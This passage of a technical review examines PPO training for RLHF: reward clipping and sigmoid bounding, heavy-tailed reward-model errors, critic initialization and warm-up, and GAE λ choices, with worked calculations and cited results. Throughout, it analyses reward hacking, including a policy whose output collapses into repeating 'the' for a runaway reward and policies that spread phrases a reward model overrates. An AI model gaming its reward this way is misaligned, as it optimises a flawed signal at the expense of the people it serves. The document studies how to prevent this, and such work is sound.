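Garg and colleagues also replaced PPO's three kinds of clipping with a robust average. They split each batch into blocks, averaged the gradients within each block and took a geometric median of those averages, which gives less weight to a block far from the others. This performed nearly as well as standard PPO on seven tasks. In RLHF, a one-off spike would distort only one block, so it should have little effect on the median. A flaw that appears in a tenth of all responses would affect nearly every block, so the median would not remove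 it.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* used the usual safeguards (ratio clipping, gradient clipping, advantage whitening and value-loss clipping) in its PPO runs, including those that collapsed with raw scores.

### A runaway reward in PPO

The most extreme example is an artificial test from 2024, in which Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with PPO. They treated a learned reward model's score as the true quality of a response and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The trainer adjusted the KL penalty during the run to keep the divergence near a target of 0.5 and did not clip the rewards.

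Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text but used "the" more often than normal. Later its responses were mostly that word, and the reward passed 10⁹. A critic that still predicted a few points would have had a squared error of about 10¹⁸.

An ordinary critic did not prevent the runaway, but the experiment does not show whether it made matters worse, because Kwa and colleagues did not vary the critic or repeat the run without one. The bonus was also a repeatable flaw, and the policy could increase it at will, so even a perfect critic would have left the incentive in place. Kwa and colleagues say that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

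The limit must apply to each score separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a trainer limits only the policy's average reward, the optimal policies may be no more useful than the starting model. A few enormous errors can bring the average close to the limit, after which the policy gains more by reducing the KL penalty than by improving its responses.

### The tails of real reward models

Real reward models seem much better behaved than this artificial one. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, Starling's scores were roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked normal, but an outlier made it unclear whether Starling's were.

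They also searched automatically for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary text, but Llama was extremely unlikely to generate it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, which is very little for a KL divergence of about 13.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were trained for. To study heavy tails, the researchers had to create them by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. The eighth power turns a 2 into 256 and a 3 into 6,561 without changing which response ranks higher.

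They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a KL penalty. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, which shows that heavy-tailed rewards can seriously harm training even without a critic. Replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which more severely penalizes large increases in the probability of a few responses, prevented the collapse. Zhang and colleagues also found heavier upper tails when the policy optimized adversarially against a reward model.

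The samples of ordinary text cannot rule out rare spikes. An error that occurs once in 100,000 responses would probably not appear among 16,000 texts, but it would occur about ten times in a PPO run with a million responses. Training also changes the text that the reward model scores. Light tails also don't guarantee safety, since PPO failed on the Gemma and Llama models even though nobody had made the rewards artificially heavy-tailed.

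### What bounding costs

Bounding the reward shrinks real differences among very good responses. In the sigmoid example, a response that scores 7 gets a reward only 0.016 higher than one that scores 5. If the reward model is right about both, training only weakly favors the better one.

The information the sigmoid discards may not have mattered much in the experiments. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* compared the reward model's preference probabilities with win rates judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together up to a probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference, but were less closely related beyond that. A more accurate reward model might stay informative at higher scores, and the sigmoid would then discard more useful information. The paper also reports that PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept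 the policy good for longer, which makes it easier to stop training in time.

Saturation can also create outliers at the low end. Suppose the policy has improved until most responses score between 5 and 7, and one response still scores 1. Without shaping, that response lies 4 points below the lowest of the others, or twice their range. After the sigmoid, it lies 0.48 below them, or about 31 times their range. The response should get a lower reward, but it would now dominate the whitened batch with a large negative advantage, which is the kind ratio clipping limits least.

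In some tasks, the size of extreme outcomes matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a system that trades stocks, where profits and losses are naturally heavy-tailed. With a bounded reward, the system would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. They note that researchers training agents on Atari games nevertheless routinely clipped each change in score to between −1 and 1.

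A policy can still learn to exploit a flaw in the reward after the reward is bounded. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of an overrated phrase by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward between responses with and without the phrase. In the example, the sigmoid reduces Δ from 19 to 0.5. With β = 0.05, the odds still rise by a factor of about 22,000, and a phrase that appeared in one response out of 512 now appears in almost 98% of responses.

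Bounding makes it easier to choose a KL penalty that works. With bounded scores and β = 0.2, the phrase would appear in only about 2% of responses, while the odds of getting a sound response that scores 3 rather than one that scores 1 would rise almost sevenfold. With raw scores, β would have to be 7.6 to hold the phrase to 2%, and those odds would rise by only 30%.

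## Starting the value network from the reward model or the policy, and warming it up

A sigmoid limits the range of scores the critic has to predict, but in the first batches the critic's predictions depend mostly on its starting weights. If those predictions are bad, the advantages are wrong for every response, even those without a spurious score. Researchers disagree about which weights to start from and how much to train the critic before the policy's first update.

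### Two sets of starting weights

The trainer can start the value network as a copy of the reward model, including the layer that outputs the score. The trainer then reads the output at every token instead of only the last one.

The value network can start as a copy of the policy, or of the supervised model the policy started from. The trainer replaces the layer that predicts the next token with a new value head, which has a vector w containing one weight for each entry of the last hidden state h. The prediction is the weighted sum wᵀh, sometimes plus a constant bias. The trainer fills w with zeros or small random numbers. The copy can represent text as well as the policy can, but it hasn't been trained to predict rewards, so its first predictions are a constant or noise.

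Ouyang and colleagues initialized InstructGPT's value network from the reward model, and Huang and colleagues did the same when they reproduced OpenAI's summarization experiments. Huang and colleagues, citing earlier work, say this improves the first gradients the policy receives and reduces how far the policy drifts from its original abilities during training. The value network also starts on the right scale. If the reward model usually scores finished responses between −5 and 8, the value network already outputs numbers in that range.

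### Low scores for unfinished text

A reward model is trained to score only finished responses, and its outputs for unfinished text can be far too low. Huang and colleagues report the outputs of a small reward model for a summary that begins "Been with GF for" and ends "leave me alone?". The outputs lie between −4.5 and −7.0 over the opening words, climb from −4.6 to 0.2 over the closing words, and reach 0.65 for the finished summary. A good value network would predict close to the average final score from the first word onwards.

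*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes the reward model a poor start for tasks with long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, where the model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. An automatic checker gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With λ = 0.95 and a critic started from a reward model, responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell. The checker scored only the answer, so it was unlikely to favor short responses, and Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages.

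Yuan and colleagues found that the critic's predictions were lowest and the advantages highest at the start of a response. Each new token makes the text look a little more complete, so the prediction rises and the one-step error is slightly positive. GAE adds up the errors from each token onward, so early tokens get the largest advantages. They conclude that PPO favors early tokens, and therefore short responses.

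An example shows why λ matters here. Suppose every finished response scores 1, and the copied critic's prediction rises evenly from −5 to 1 over a response of normal length. Halfway through, the critic predicts −2. If the policy ends the response there, the response still scores 1, so the end-of-text token gets an advantage of 1 − (−2) = 3. The table compares this with the advantage of a token that continues the response to its normal length.

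| Normal length in tokens | Stop halfway | Continue, λ = 1 | Continue, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 3 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.06 |

At λ = 1, the critic's low prediction raises the advantages of stopping and continuing by the same amount. At λ = 0.95, stopping immediately replaces the low prediction with the real score, while continuing gets credit mainly for small rises in the prediction. PPO then favors stopping even if it lowers the score somewhat, and this preference grows stronger with length.

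This may be why Huang and colleagues saw no such collapse, though they started the value network the same way and used the same λ. Their policies wrote at most 53 tokens, and a summary that breaks off halfway probably loses far more than a point of reward. GPT-3.5 preferred their best policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

### Value pretraining

To correct the critic before PPO begins, Yuan and colleagues freeze the starting policy, sample responses from it, and train the critic to predict the observed return at every token. These targets contain none of the critic's own predictions, so its initial errors cannot feed back into its training. They then save the critic and use it to start the PPO runs. Their instructions are to train until the value loss and the explained variance are both low, but "low" must be a slip for explained variance, which rises as a critic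 improves.

The value loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast stage as the critic finding the right range and the slow stage as the critic learning which tokens help. To see whether the slow stage matters, they varied how long they pretrained the critic and compared the policies after 100 steps of PPO.

| Pretraining steps | AIME (competition math) | GPQA (science) | Codeforces (programming) |
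|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.6% | 43.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 30.1% | 48.5% | 8.6% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 48.4% | 8.9% |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic overfits after 100 steps. But only the AIME score fell noticeably, and AIME has few problems, so the drop could be noise. Scores on all three tests rose between 50 and 100 steps.

Response length no longer collapsed after pretraining, which is the clearest evidence for the diagnosis. The effect on accuracy is harder to isolate because no reported run leaves out only the pretraining. On AIME, plain PPO reached 5.6%, GRPO reached 35.8%, and the full method, which combines pretraining with separate λ values for the critic and the policy, reached 41.9%. A version with pretraining but a shared λ reached 29.4%. Three of its four reported scores match those of a run with a policy λ of 1, so this version apparently differs from plain PPO in its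 λ as well as its critic. By the calculation above, setting λ to 1 would remove the pressure to stop early even without pretraining.

### Two starts with similar results

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared a critic started from the reward model with one started from the supervised model and found that both converged to similar results. Their experiments differ from those of Yuan and colleagues in several ways that would make the critic's starting point matter less.

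They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for Chinese dialogue, where answers are far shorter than long mathematical reasoning. Their reward model also supplied the rewards, so a value network copied from it started with the right scale. In the mathematics experiments, the rewards came instead from a checker with a different scale. They raised the learning rates gradually over the first 10% of training, which limits the damage from bad early advantages, and set the critic's rate to 3.3 times the policy's. Yuan and colleagues add that bad updates can do more harm when the starting policy is strong. Their model already reasoned at length before PPO, and a few bad updates can destroy that habit.

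For ordinary RLHF with responses of a few hundred tokens, the dialogue experiment is the closer guide, but still a fairly loose one. Zheng and colleagues trained on a subset of their data and stopped such comparisons once they had seen enough, before the policies were at their best. The critics also gave similar results only on average, which doesn't show how each one treats a response that the reward model badly overrates.

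### A critic with the reward model's blind spots

A critic copied from the reward model starts with the weights of the model whose errors it is supposed to damp. Zheng and colleagues describe a question about the gymnast Zou Kai for which their reward model scored a longer biography with invented facts well above a correct one. A critic copied from that reward model would initially give the finished false biography the same high score. But the advantages depend on the critic's predictions for unfinished text, which the reward model was never trained to score. The prediction might jump at the first invented title, or it might rise only near the end.

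The table gives advantages at λ = 0.95 for four possible critics in the first batch, which has 512 responses, one with a spurious score of 20. As before, every response has 200 tokens and should score 1, and the overrated phrase ends at token 120. The values predicted by both copies rise evenly from −5 towards 1 over an ordinary response, and one copy's value also jumps by 14 after the phrase.

| Starting critic | Ordinary response, token 1 | Ordinary response, token 200 | Spiked response, end of phrase | Spiked response, token 200 |
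|---|---|---|---|---|
| New head, predicts 0 | 0.00004 | 1 | 0.33 | 20 |
| Reward-model copy, no jump | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 19 |
| Reward-model copy, jumps at the phrase | 0.60 | 0.03 | 14.7 | 5 |
| Warmed up, predicts 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 19 |

If the copy shares the reward model's flaw, it damps the advantage at the last token from 19 to 5 but raises the advantage at the phrase itself to 14.7, about 47 times as much as with the warmed-up critic. PPO would therefore reinforce that specific phrase from the first batch, without the critic first having to learn the flaw during training. At λ = 1, the average push towards the phrase is the same for all four critics, because each prediction is only a baseline.

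A critic copied from the reward model would keep predicting the spurious reward even with more training, because the reward model keeps giving scores that match the prediction. A critic started from the policy gradually learns to predict the spurious reward too, so the choice of start would only affect how early it does so.

A value network copied from the reward model might help a little with a one-off error. If the erroneous score depends on an unusual combination of words, the network's prediction may already be high once most of those words have appeared. The final tokens then get less undeserved credit, and the tokens where the prediction rose get more.

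All of this is inferred from how the two networks are built, rather than measured. A researcher could check it without running PPO by applying each starting critic to responses with a feature the reward model is known to overrate and seeing where the predictions rise. The summaries without spaces from Huang and colleagues would be a natural test, since they released their trained models.

### Getting the scale right

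A critic with a new head avoids inherited blind spots but has to learn the scale of the rewards from scratch. *T1* reports an early run, with a reward of 0 or 1 for each terminal task, in which the new critic's explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative at 30 of 58 logged steps. In the main run, which began with a warmed-up critic, explained variance never went negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

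The warm-up was one pass over about 15,000 tasks. The policy also trained during this pass, but the trainer kept only the critic, which then needed just two more rounds of responses to adjust to the main run. In Yuan and colleagues' procedure, by contrast, the critic trains only on responses from a frozen policy. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of warm-up, because the main run used different tasks and rewarded the number of checks a solution passed.

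A value of −33.6 sounds worse than it would be with a learned reward model. If a critic's predictions are unrelated to the returns, explained variance is

EV = −Var(V) / Var(G)

so it depends on how widely the rewards vary. Suppose the policy solved a tenth of the tasks. The returns then have a variance of 0.09, and −33.6 corresponds to predictions with a standard deviation of about 1.7. With reward-model scores that themselves have a standard deviation of 1.7, the same predictions would give an explained variance of about −1.

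*T1* also increased the critic's learning rate. The listed rate for the main run is 15 times the policy's, although the paper's introduction gives a factor of 30. In smaller runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the factor from 10 to 20 increased explained variance from −39 to 0.11, and a factor of 30 shortened the warm-up further. The reward stayed flat across these settings, so the critic's accuracy was evidently not limiting the policy in those runs.

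Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate Android phones on eight tasks, with a language model judging whether each attempt succeeded. Starting with a randomly initialized critic and no warm-up led to immediate collapse. They attribute this to the critic predicting values outside the range of the returns, which lay between 0 and 1. Training the critic before the policy's first update prevented the collapse. In their main run, this warm-up lasted 30 steps.

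Beechey and colleagues also prevented the collapse with much less compute by setting the head's random weights to zero and its bias to 0.1, so that the critic initially predicted 0.1 everywhere. This change was enough on its own, and the policy learned faster because its updates could begin immediately. They still recommend a warm-up in case the chosen constant is wrong.

Much of the benefit of warm-up may therefore come from the fast stage that Yuan and colleagues describe, in which the critic's predictions reach the right range. A trainer with a learned reward model could get this part of the benefit with little compute by scoring a few hundred responses from the starting policy and setting the critic's output bias to their average score. The median would be safer if the scores might include a spurious spike. One score of 20 among 511 scores of 1 raises the average only to 1.04, but a score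 of 2,000 would raise it to 4.9.

A constant critic has no blind spots, and its effect on a spike is similar to that of the warmed-up critic in the table. But it predicts the same value for easy and hard prompts. Pan and colleagues likewise found that a plain batch average worked well until the critic was ready.

### Gradients from a new head

Learning the slow part, which tokens and prompts lead to high rewards, requires changes throughout the critic. *S3AC* explains why a new head can get in the way. Let e be the critic's error at a token, the prediction minus the reward. The gradients of half the squared error are

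for the head: e · h

for the hidden state, and through it the rest of the network: e · w

The hidden state h has a much larger norm than the new head's weights w. If each of h's 2,048 entries has a size of about 1, h has a norm of about 45, while the starting weights that *S3AC* recommends give w a norm of about 0.02. In a 35-billion-parameter model, the head's 2,048 parameters accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm during the first ten updates.

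Gradient clipping scales all gradients by the same factor, so when the head's gradient is very large, clipping also shrinks the already small gradient for the rest of the network. *S3AC* therefore starts the head with smaller weights (a standard deviation of 1/2,049 instead of 0.01) and raises the clipping limit from 1 to 10.

The smaller weights lowered the average loss over the first 20 updates from 0.72 to 0.45, and the loss at the end of pretraining from 0.24 to 0.21. The higher limit reduced the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5% but left the final loss at 0.20, so clipping the gradients did little lasting harm in that test. One likely reason is that Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each parameter's step by its recent gradients, which cancels much of the effect of shrinking all the gradients by a constant factor.

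A critic copied from the reward model should have less of this imbalance because its head is already trained. This practical advantage does not depend on how accurate the critic's first predictions are.

### The responses the critic learns from

A frozen starting policy can produce many responses without producing every kind. In the *S3AC* experiments, only 5.0% of the starting policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 steps of training. A critic trained only on the early responses would learn to predict failure for very long responses, and would keep doing so while the policy learned to use the extra length well.

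*S3AC* therefore pools responses from policies of different strengths, saved during earlier experiments. Early in PPO, the critic trained on this pool had higher explained variance and lower loss than one trained only on the starting policy's responses. The gap narrowed as the other critic learned from new responses, and the final averages over seven tests were 80.8% with the pooled critic and 79.9% with the other. The pool also held five times as many responses and almost ten times as many tokens, so variety may not account for all of even this small difference.

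The choice of responses made a larger difference in *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026), which trains a model to decide when a question needs a search or a calculation. The critic makes a prediction only where the model starts or finishes using a tool, or before the final answer. The change from one prediction to the next becomes the advantage for every token between them, so one response can get credit for a good search and blame for misreading its result.

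To build the warm-up data, the researchers sorted questions by whether the base model could answer them without tools, then generated responses to each question with tools forced and with tools forbidden. The critic was therefore trained on cases where tools affect success and cases where they don't. Calibration error, the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate, was 0.043 after warm-up on this mixture, 0.137 after warm-up on randomly chosen data and 0.238 with no warm-up.

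Leaving out the warm-up lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, by about 9 percentage points. Part of the drop probably occurred because the critic is a small head on the policy's own network, so gradients from the untrained head alter weights the policy needs to generate text. A separate critic can harm the policy only through the advantages. With a shared network and an unbounded reward, a spurious score would change the policy through the critic's squared error as well as through the advantages. Kumar and colleagues did not face this problem because their rewards were 0 or 1 and their critic's predictions stayed in the same range.

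### Flaws that appear after warm-up

During warm-up, spurious scores cannot affect the policy, because its weights do not change. Afterwards, warm-up helps only with the kinds of response the critic has seen. Suppose warm-up uses 100 batches of 512 responses from the starting policy. A phrase that occurs once in 512 responses will appear about 100 times, enough for the critic to start learning that high scores follow it, but a flaw that occurs once in 100,000 responses has a 60% chance of never appearing.

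Even if the rare flaw does appear, training puts little pressure on the critic to learn it, because predicting a 19-point bonus that occurs once in 100,000 responses lowers the average squared error by only 0.0036. Ordinary scores with a standard deviation of 1.7 have a variance of 2.9, so learning almost any real difference between prompts would lower the error more.

PPO then changes which responses are common. Zheng and colleagues found that, as standard PPO continued, the distribution of scores from a learned reward model moved away from its original shape and developed a long upper tail, because the policy had found patterns that the reward model overrates. A critic warmed up on the starting policy's responses has been trained on few examples from that tail. Its value estimates therefore lag behind the inflated scores as these patterns start to spread, which at λ = 0.95 keeps most of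 the undeserved credit near the end of the response.

Pooling responses from several policies, as *S3AC* does, would close this gap in the critic's experience, but it could be harmful if the reward model is flawed. If the pool included responses from an earlier run that had exploited the reward model, the new critic would learn from their inflated scores to predict a high reward as soon as the overrated phrase appeared. PPO would then assign the credit to the phrase from the start, as with the copy that shares the reward model's blind spot. In the *S3AC* experiments, a checker gave the same reward to every correct answer, so experience with later policies could only make the critic more accurate.

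A trainer who knows about the flaw could correct the scores of those old responses before using them for warm-up. The critic would then start out predicting an ordinary reward after the phrase. These predictions would last only briefly, because the critic keeps training on the uncorrected reward model's scores during PPO.

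## How far the advantages should rely on the value network

However the critic starts out, λ sets how much its predictions matter to the policy. With a single score R at the last token T and no KL penalty, GAE gives token t the advantage

Âₜ = λ^(T−t) R + (1 − λ) [ V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + … + λ^(T−t−1) V(s_T) ] − V(sₜ)

The weights on the score and on the critic's later predictions always add up to 1, so lowering λ moves weight from the score to those predictions.

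At λ = 1, the whole spike enters the advantage of every token in the response, but the critic is only a baseline, so its errors don't bias the update. When λ is below 1, the spike has less direct effect on tokens further from the end of the response, but errors the critic learned from previous spikes bias the update.

### Credit that arrives later

These two effects can be the same size. Among the 200-token responses that deserve a reward of 1, one got 20. An ordinary word at token 60 of that response gets an undeserved advantage of 19 at λ = 1, but about 0.01 at λ = 0.95.

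The critic then trains on the spike. Suppose n responses in every batch contain the word. After each batch, the critic moves its prediction for text containing the word a fraction η of the way to those responses' average return, and it keeps predicting 1 before the word. The spike raises that average by 19/n, so the critic's error becomes 19η/n. Each clean batch shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − η. Over all later batches, the errors add up to

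(19η/n) (1 + (1 − η) + (1 − η)² + …) = 19/n

At λ = 0.95, nearly all of the error becomes an undeserved advantage for the word in each of the n responses that contain it. The total is therefore n × 19/n = 19, the same as at λ = 1, and doesn't depend on how common the word is or how fast the critic learns.

In this example, a lower λ delays the spike's effect but doesn't remove it. The credit arrives in small amounts over many responses, so the policy still benefits from smaller steps. *Trust the Critic More* uses the extreme case, λ = 0, where the policy's update no longer requires a final reward. A spike could then reach the policy only through the critic.

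The calculation assumes that the critic's prediction rises exactly at the word, which may not happen with real critics. It also assumes that the critic's training target at token 60 contains the spike, which depends on a second λ.

### Separate settings for the critic and the policy

Standard PPO uses the same λ to compute the advantages and the critic's targets. When λ is 0.95, the target 100 tokens before the end of the spiked response is about 1.1, so the critic learns almost nothing about the spike at that token. For the same reason, it learns almost nothing there about deserved scores.

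Yuan and colleagues consider this a main cause of PPO's failure on long reasoning. Their method, decoupled GAE, computes the advantages twice, with λ = 1 to build the critic's targets and λ = 0.95 to update the policy. They argue that the critic can tolerate the extra noise of λ = 1 because a response has only one final reward, rather than many noisy rewards that accumulate. The policy tolerates noise less well, so it keeps the lower λ.

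They also argue that any value function can be used to compute the policy's advantages without adding bias. But their derivation removes only the prediction at the current token, so errors in the predictions at later tokens still bias the update.

To test the policy's setting, Yuan and colleagues kept the critic's λ at 1 and varied the other.

| Policy λ | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
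| 0.9 | 34.3% | 48.1% | 11.7% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% | 48.7% | 12.8% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% | 48.3% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 46.9% | 8.4% |

Some reliance on the critic clearly helped here. Even with λ = 0.99, the final score has a weight of only 0.00004 in the advantage of a token a thousand tokens before the end, so in long responses the policy learned the early reasoning almost entirely from the critic's predictions.

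The ablation provides less evidence about the critic's λ, because the run without decoupled GAE apparently used λ = 1 for both networks instead of 0.95.

Decoupling has a drawback with spikes that does not appear when rewards are only 1 and −1. With λ = 1 for the critic, the target is 20 at all 200 tokens of the spiked response, and the average excess over the correct target rises from 1.9 (at λ = 0.95) to 19. The critic learns more from every score, including the wrong ones, and a policy with λ = 0.95 then relies on the critic's estimates.

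### A λ that depends on length

A fixed λ treats short and long responses very differently. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, choose λ for each response so that the GAE weights, which sum to about 1/(1 − λ), grow in proportion to the response's length H:

1 / (1 − λ) = αH, so λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

They use α = 0.05 for the policy and keep λ = 1 for the critic's targets. The table shows the result of applying the rule to the 19-point spike with a critic that predicts 1 everywhere.

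| Response length | λ | Advantage a tenth of the response before the end | The same with λ fixed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.9 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.998 | 2.6 | 0 |

The spike now covers about the same fraction of every response, which means many more tokens in a long one. The undeserved advantages sum to 190 in the short response and 9,500 in the long one, whereas a fixed λ of 0.95 gives 380 in both. Below 400 tokens, a typical length in ordinary RLHF, the rule sets λ below the usual 0.95 and so relies more on the critic. At 20 tokens λ reaches zero, so shorter responses need a floor on λ.

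Yue and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with VAPO and removed one component of the method at a time. The full method scored 60% on AIME 2024. It scored 45% without the length-adaptive rule, 33% without decoupled GAE, and 11% without a pretrained critic. The 33% result is better evidence for a separate critic λ than Yuan and colleagues' own ablation. Three repeats of the full method all peaked at 60% or 61%, so chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

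A weaker critic can make even light bootstrapping harmful. Qi and colleagues ran a small-scale test using only problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve sometimes, so a sound method should have learned to solve nearly all of them. They used a PPO variant that limits the absolute change in a token's probability. Training was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at 0.99. The critic had no warm-up, and it predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. When they restricted its output to that range, training at 0.99 became stable too. A learned reward model's scores have no known range, so applying this fix there would require an artificial limit.

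With the bounded critic, a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell after an early peak. Setting λ to 1 prevented the fall but slowed learning. The length-adaptive rule with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise.

Venkatraman and colleagues found a benefit from setting λ even closer to 1. On Reasoning Gym, λ = 0.999888 led to clearly higher rewards than λ = 1, averaged over two runs. They chose this value so that the final score keeps 40% of its weight at the first token of an 8,192-token response. A search over only 0.95 and 1 would miss such settings.

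These values of λ are nearly identical, but they produce very different advantages from the same spike. The table shows the advantages for a 19-point spike in a long response, again with a flat critic.

| Setting | Source | First token | Average over the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | *VAPO* | almost 0 | 0.95 |
| α = 0.4 | Qi and colleagues | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| λ = 0.999888 at 8,192 tokens | Venkatraman and colleagues | 7.6 | 12.4 |
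| λ = 1 | – | 19 | 19 |

The larger settings in the table leave much of the spike's direct effect in place. They suited tasks whose final reward, unlike a spurious score, could be trusted.

### Batch size and the critic's bias

A trainer can also reduce noise by sampling more responses. Wei and colleagues ask when that makes the critic unnecessary. They describe each method of estimating the policy gradient with two numbers:

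- Alignment, c, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true gradient of the expected reward. It equals 1 when the average points in exactly the right direction.
- Noise scale, ν, is the variance of the gradient from a single response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is approximately

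c / √(1 + ν/B)

Random errors differ from response to response, so they partly cancel in an average, and ν/B shrinks as the batch grows. A critic's bias doesn't cancel, because if the critic overvalues a word, every response with that word pushes the policy in the same wrong direction. A larger batch only makes the estimate of that wrong average more precise, so the cosine can approach c but not exceed it.

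Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000. The formula gives these expected cosines:

| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 1,024 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 65,536 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The two methods are equal at a batch size of about 5,700. Less bootstrapping raises PPO's alignment and moves that point to larger batches.

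Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The control runs used two simulated tasks, the simple Pendulum and the more complex HalfCheetah, lasting 5, 25 or 200 steps. In the language-model runs, a 3-billion-parameter model solved math problems and a 4-billion-parameter model carried out long tasks at a computer terminal. PPO used the length-adaptive rule with λ = 1 for the critic's targets. In the table, "GRPO from 256" means GRPO led at a batch size of 256 and at every larger size tested. "Tie from" gives the batch size from which PPO no longer led, and means the two methods were level at the largest size.

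| Task | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO from 65,536 | tie from 65,536 | tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO from 4,096 | tie from 16,384 | PPO ahead |
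| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | tie from 256 | PPO ahead | PPO ahead |
| Math | GRPO from 1,024 | tie from 1,024 | tie from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | not tested | tie from 2,048 | tie from 2,048 |

PPO generally outperformed GRPO with small batches. On math with batches of four, PPO at α = 0.5 averaged 43.0%, compared with 40.3% for GRPO. With 4,096 responses, GRPO reached 48.1% and the heavily bootstrapped PPO reached 46.9%. The terminal results follow the same pattern, but each comes from a single training run. On the control tasks, PPO scored almost exactly the same at λ = 1 as at α = 1.5, so removing the remaining bootstrapping made little difference.

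Wei and colleagues also measured the gradients directly on those tasks, using about two million simulated episodes as the reference. The formula's predictions were typically within 0.003 of the measured cosines on HalfCheetah and within 0.015 on Pendulum. At α = 0.1, alignment fell further as training went on. GRPO's noise scale on HalfCheetah rose from 144 at 5 steps to 4,032 at 200, which helps explain why a critic remained useful on longer tasks.

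### Larger batches with unbounded scores

All these rewards lay between 0 and 1. Wei and colleagues' upper limit on the gradient's variance grows with the square of the largest possible reward, so raising that reward from 1 to 20 makes the limit 400 times as high. The error estimate for their cosine formula also holds only if extreme gradients are rare enough, which bounded rewards help to guarantee.

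Even spikes of a fixed size raise the noise considerably. An extra 19 points in one response out of 512 adds 0.70 to the variance of the rewards. If the ordinary variance is 0.25, as it is for a checker that passes half of all answers, the total variance nearly quadruples, so the trainer would need roughly four times as many responses to keep the noise at the same level.

Averaging reduces error more slowly when the scores have heavy enough tails. For example, if the chance of a score above x falls in proportion to x^(−1.5), the variance is infinite and the typical error of an average shrinks with the cube root of the batch size instead of the square root. Increasing the batch from 128 to 8,192 responses then reduces the error fourfold instead of eightfold, while the largest score in the batch typically becomes 16 times as large.

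Larger batches also contain more spikes. If one sample in 512 has a spike, about a fifth of batches of 128 contain any, but nearly every batch of 4,096 does, with eight on average. The spikes within a batch partly cancel if they are unrelated errors, but if they all come from one phrase that the reward model overrates, nearly every large batch pushes the policy towards that phrase, whereas only some small batches would.

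Spikes could therefore raise or lower the best λ. When the final score is sometimes wildly wrong, a lower λ removes more noise, which favors relying on the critic. But a critic trained on those scores makes larger errors, which lowers its alignment. Wei and colleagues measured neither effect in their runs.

### Where the spike falls when predictions are flat

The postponed credit reaches a word only if the critic's prediction rises at that word. Real critics' predictions are flat, which Li, Yan and colleagues call value flattening. In their experiments, the flattening worsened during training, even as the critic got better at telling right responses from wrong ones. In a simulated maze, the predictions also became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

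With a flat critic, a lower λ keeps the spike away from early tokens. At λ = 0.95, about 95% of the total undeserved advantage falls on the last 59 tokens. With VAPO's α of 0.05, the same share falls on the last 15% of the response.

A flat critic can still do harm after a one-off spike. Suppose its predictions are 0.5 too high everywhere and a response is about to end. If the response ends now and gets the correct reward of 1, the end-of-text token has an advantage of −0.5. If it continues for another 100 tokens and gets the same reward, the next token has an advantage of only −0.003 at λ = 0.95, because λ shrinks the effect of the later error with each token. PPO would favor longer responses until the critic's predictions came back down. At λ = 1, both choices have an advantage of −0.5, so PPO would not favor the longer response.

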